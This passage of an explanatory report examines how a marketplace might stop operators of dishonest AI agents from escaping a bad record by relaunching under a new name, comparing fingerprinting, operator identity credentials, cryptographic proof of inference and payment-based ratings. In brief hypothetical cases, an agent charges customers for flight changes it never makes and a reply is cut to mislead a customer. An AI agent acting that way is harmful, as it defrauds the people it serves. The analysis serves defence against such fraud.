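Sharing flags between marketplaces would multiply the harm to honest newcomers. If several marketplaces use the same method and one wrongly matches an agent to Marlow, the others probably will too. The agent's operator and anyone reviewing the case might mistake five rejections that repeat one error for five independent judgements.

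Recognition also creates privacy risks. A marketplace has to keep transcripts to compare writing, and these contain customers' names, travel plans and complaints. A good linker could also connect agents whose operator keeps them apart for a legitimate reason, such as a travel service and a support line for people in debt. The marketplace could reduce these risks by storing only the measurements it needs, deleting them after a fixed period and using them only to investigate misconduct.

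### Identifiers tied to a person or firm

The marketplace could ask who is responsible for Tern instead of trying to infer it. If each agent's identifier were tied to a person or firm, a bad record would stay with the operator through any change of model, prompt, harness or name. That record would also rarely affect honest newcomers, since they don't share a legal identity with Marlow's operator.

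This requires cooperation, and whether anyone can demand it depends on the setting. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish environments where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules from open ones with no central authority. A marketplace belongs to the first group and can make identification a condition of listing. An airline on the open web can refuse unidentified visitors, but it would also turn away honest ones. Reid and colleagues say their proposed controls still need agent identity standards, among other infrastructure.

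The identifier doesn't have to be public. The marketplace, or an intermediary it trusts, could hold the operator's legal name and show customers only a stable pseudonym. This would protect honest operators from customers and competitors, though not from a data breach at the intermediary. With a blind signature of the kind Friedman and Resnick described, even the intermediary couldn't connect the pseudonym to the operator.

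Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *Anduin* that an identity credential certifies who someone is, not how good their service is, and that identity standards for people translate poorly to software agents. These objections matter less for whitewashing, because reviews and test orders can measure the quality of the service, and the credential only has to keep the results attached to the operator. A person or firm holds the credential, so the agent doesn't need an identity of its own.

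Fronts are a more serious weakness. Marlow's operator could borrow a friend's details or set up a company with another director. Fingerprints can help here, but fewer offenders are left for them to find. Suppose identity checks catch 12 of the 20 returning offenders and the other eight use fronts. A perfect model identifier would then flag those eight and the same 98 honest agents, so fewer than 8% of its flags would be right. The marketplace would do better to look at matches where the operator's identity is also new, or where two supposedly separate firms pay into one account.

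Fingerprints can also show that the agent behind a verified identity has changed. An operator with a good record might sell the account or lend it to Marlow's operator, and a sudden change in the model and writing style would be a reason to ask whether this had happened. Honest operators change models too, and their suppliers sometimes do it for them, so the change alone shouldn't count as misconduct.

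### Cryptographic proof of the model

Cryptography could prove which model produced an answer, whereas behavioural tests only estimate it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that that model produced each response.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that ties the provider to specific weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each reply. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), anyone with the commitment, the question and the reply can check the proof. The check fails if the text did not come from the committed model.

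The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proof size for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
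| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics chip |
| Computing cost per chip | About 72 times that of ordinary use, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Preparing a model | About 39 minutes, which covers roughly 16 million requests |

At that speed, proving a full request takes about nine seconds. Infobae, citing Anthropic, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. A marketplace that checked 10,000 such requests a day would still have to download about 188 GB of proofs. It could check a random sample instead, as long as the operator couldn't predict which replies it would check.

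FlashProve is a research prototype. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's code repository describes it as unmaintained and that Anthropic has announced no use of it in commercial Claude services. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says there are no current plans to deploy it at Anthropic or other laboratories.

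Its limits would also rule out most working agents. According to Infobae, the context can be at most 1,024 tokens and the model must be a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. A flight agent's instructions and one customer's messages could easily exceed 1,024 tokens. The proof also covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and doesn't sample at random, while ordinary services use floating-point numbers and usually do sample. Ticong reports that none of the 192 replies the researchers took from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. An honest service would therefore have to change how it runs the model or accept a looser check with a weaker guarantee.

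*Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system, points out that FlashProve doesn't check sampling and that a reply cut short still passes verification as a shorter reply. An operator could therefore mislead a customer by cutting a model's reply from "Your flight is changed only if the airline confirms" to "Your flight is changed". *Sable*'s proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops, but they are 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's and don't keep closed weights secret.

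Other designs try to avoid the conversion to whole numbers. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, an independent researcher's preprint unconnected with Anthropic despite the name, leaves the ordinary software running and proves random samples of its calculations afterwards. If half of the relevant calculations were wrong, one random check would miss the problem half the time, and 105 checks would all miss it with a probability of

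(1 − 0.5)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰⁵

Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would then have less than a one in a trillion chance of getting such a proof accepted. But at this setting, a provider could falsify just under half of the calculations and still pass. Lowering that limit from a half to a tenth raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073. With a set of checks lighter than either of these, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took about 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

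Song's design is more relevant to Tern in one respect, because its commitment covers the hidden system prompt and the sampling rule as well as the weights. It could therefore prove that an agent still runs an approved configuration, but not that two configurations belong to the same operator. Marlow's operator could commit to a new prompt when launching Tern.

### Why a proven model leaves the operator unknown

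A valid proof shows that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply. If Marlow and Tern both rent Llama 4 Maverick, both can supply valid proofs, and so can every honest agent that rents it. The proofs would give the marketplace the perfect model identifier assumed in the estimate above, but 98 of its 118 flags would still be for honest newcomers. If the operator moved Tern to a different model, Tern's proofs would still be valid, but they would no longer link it to Marlow.

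The proof also covers only what the model wrote, not what the agent did. Tern's harness could charge a card without changing the booking, even if every message to the customer came from the proven model. The marketplace would have to ask the airline whether the booking had changed.

Evidence that is easier to obtain might serve the marketplace just as well. For example, the model supplier could sign a receipt for each reply. Song rejects receipts because the supplier is the party whose honesty is in doubt. But the marketplace suspects Marlow's operator and may trust the supplier, so a signed receipt could be enough. Another option is hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies the software it runs. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as a way to show that nobody has tampered with the code, while Song objects that it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

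The supplier also knows which account paid for the reply, which no proof of inference reveals. A receipt could include a code for that account, different for each marketplace so that marketplaces couldn't pool their records. If receipts from Marlow and Tern carried the same code, the marketplace would have evidence that they share an operator. The operator could open another account, so the strength of this evidence would depend on how carefully the supplier checks its customers. None of these systems offers such a receipt.

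Fingerprints are still useful alongside proofs. Changing a single weight produces a different commitment, so commitments can't show that two fine-tuned models share a parent. A scheme that mixes in random numbers can give two different commitments for identical weights. A test of descent that compares the models' answers could detect these relationships, and it would also work on agents whose suppliers provide no proofs.

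### Ratings from payments

Ramji and colleagues instead make a new name less useful to a cheat, without requiring anyone to recognise the cheat. Their system, Anduin, rates providers using past payments. They developed it at Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC. Their data cover 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made over 157 days through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a service as part of an ordinary web request. The median payment was one cent.

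Anduin gives each buyer its own ratings:

1. List the providers that the buyer has already paid.
2. Find other buyers that paid the same providers.
3. See which further providers those buyers paid. These are the candidates.
4. Score each candidate by how much payment connects it to the buyer along these links.

In one version of the score, each of the other buyers contributes

min(shared spending, payments to the candidate)

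Shared spending adds up the smaller of the two buyers' payments to each provider they have in common. Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $4. Another customer paid $8 each to the weather service and the candidate, and so contributes min(4, 8) = 4. A third paid each of them $1 and contributes 1, so the candidate scores 5. Ramji and colleagues prefer a version that pools the customers' connections to the buyer, which raises the score to 8.

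An operator can create thousands of fake customers and have them pay Tern, since the money only moves between the operator's own accounts. But these customers count only if they have also paid a provider that the real buyer uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that Tern's score can't exceed the amount that the fake customers pay to outside providers. If they pay those providers $10 in total, Tern's score can't exceed 10, however many fake customers there are.

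The study tested the ratings on 813 buyers that later paid an established provider for the first time, checking how often each method had ranked that provider first. It also calculated the cheapest way to put a fake provider at the top of all 813 lists.

| Rating method | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of reaching the top of every list |
|---|---|---|
| Count all the provider's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
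| Count customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin's preferred version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Anduin predicts choices about as well as counting shared customers, and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Manipulating it costs $8,259, which is 20% of everything the 813 buyers spent. A place in the top 25 costs only $310 when all customers are counted, even though that method looks safer than Anduin. An attacker who targets only the largest buyer needs $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. The real cost may be lower, because Ramji and colleagues treat money paid to outside providers as lost, but the operator receives services in return and might have needed some of them anyway.

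Anduin counts payments whether or not the buyer was satisfied. The proof assumes that an honest buyer's payment to a provider reflects genuine service. Marlow's victims paid for changes that never happened, so their payments would have improved Marlow's rating until they stopped buying. The test also measures whether Anduin predicts the next purchase, and a popular cheat could do well on it. The marketplace would need to remove refunded or disputed payments before calculating the scores.

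But when Marlow becomes Tern, those payments stay with the old name. Tern starts with no connections, and a prospective buyer sees no rating for it until another buyer who has a provider in common with them pays Tern. In the earlier deterrence calculation, this widens the gap between a good name and a new one, so the marketplace needs a lower recognition rate to make cheating unprofitable. This is another way of making newcomers earn their reputation, and it affects honest ones too. Buyers with no payment history also have no ratings to consult, and Ramji and colleagues suggest that they begin with a list of vetted providers.

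Fingerprints could help the marketplace decide which unrated newcomers to check more closely before their first customers arrive. They could also help it tell apart agents that share a payment address, whose histories Anduin merges. And if the agent using a well-rated address began to behave like a different one, the marketplace could ask whether the owner had sold the address. An honest operator's change of model would look much the same, so the marketplace should ask before it lowers the rating.
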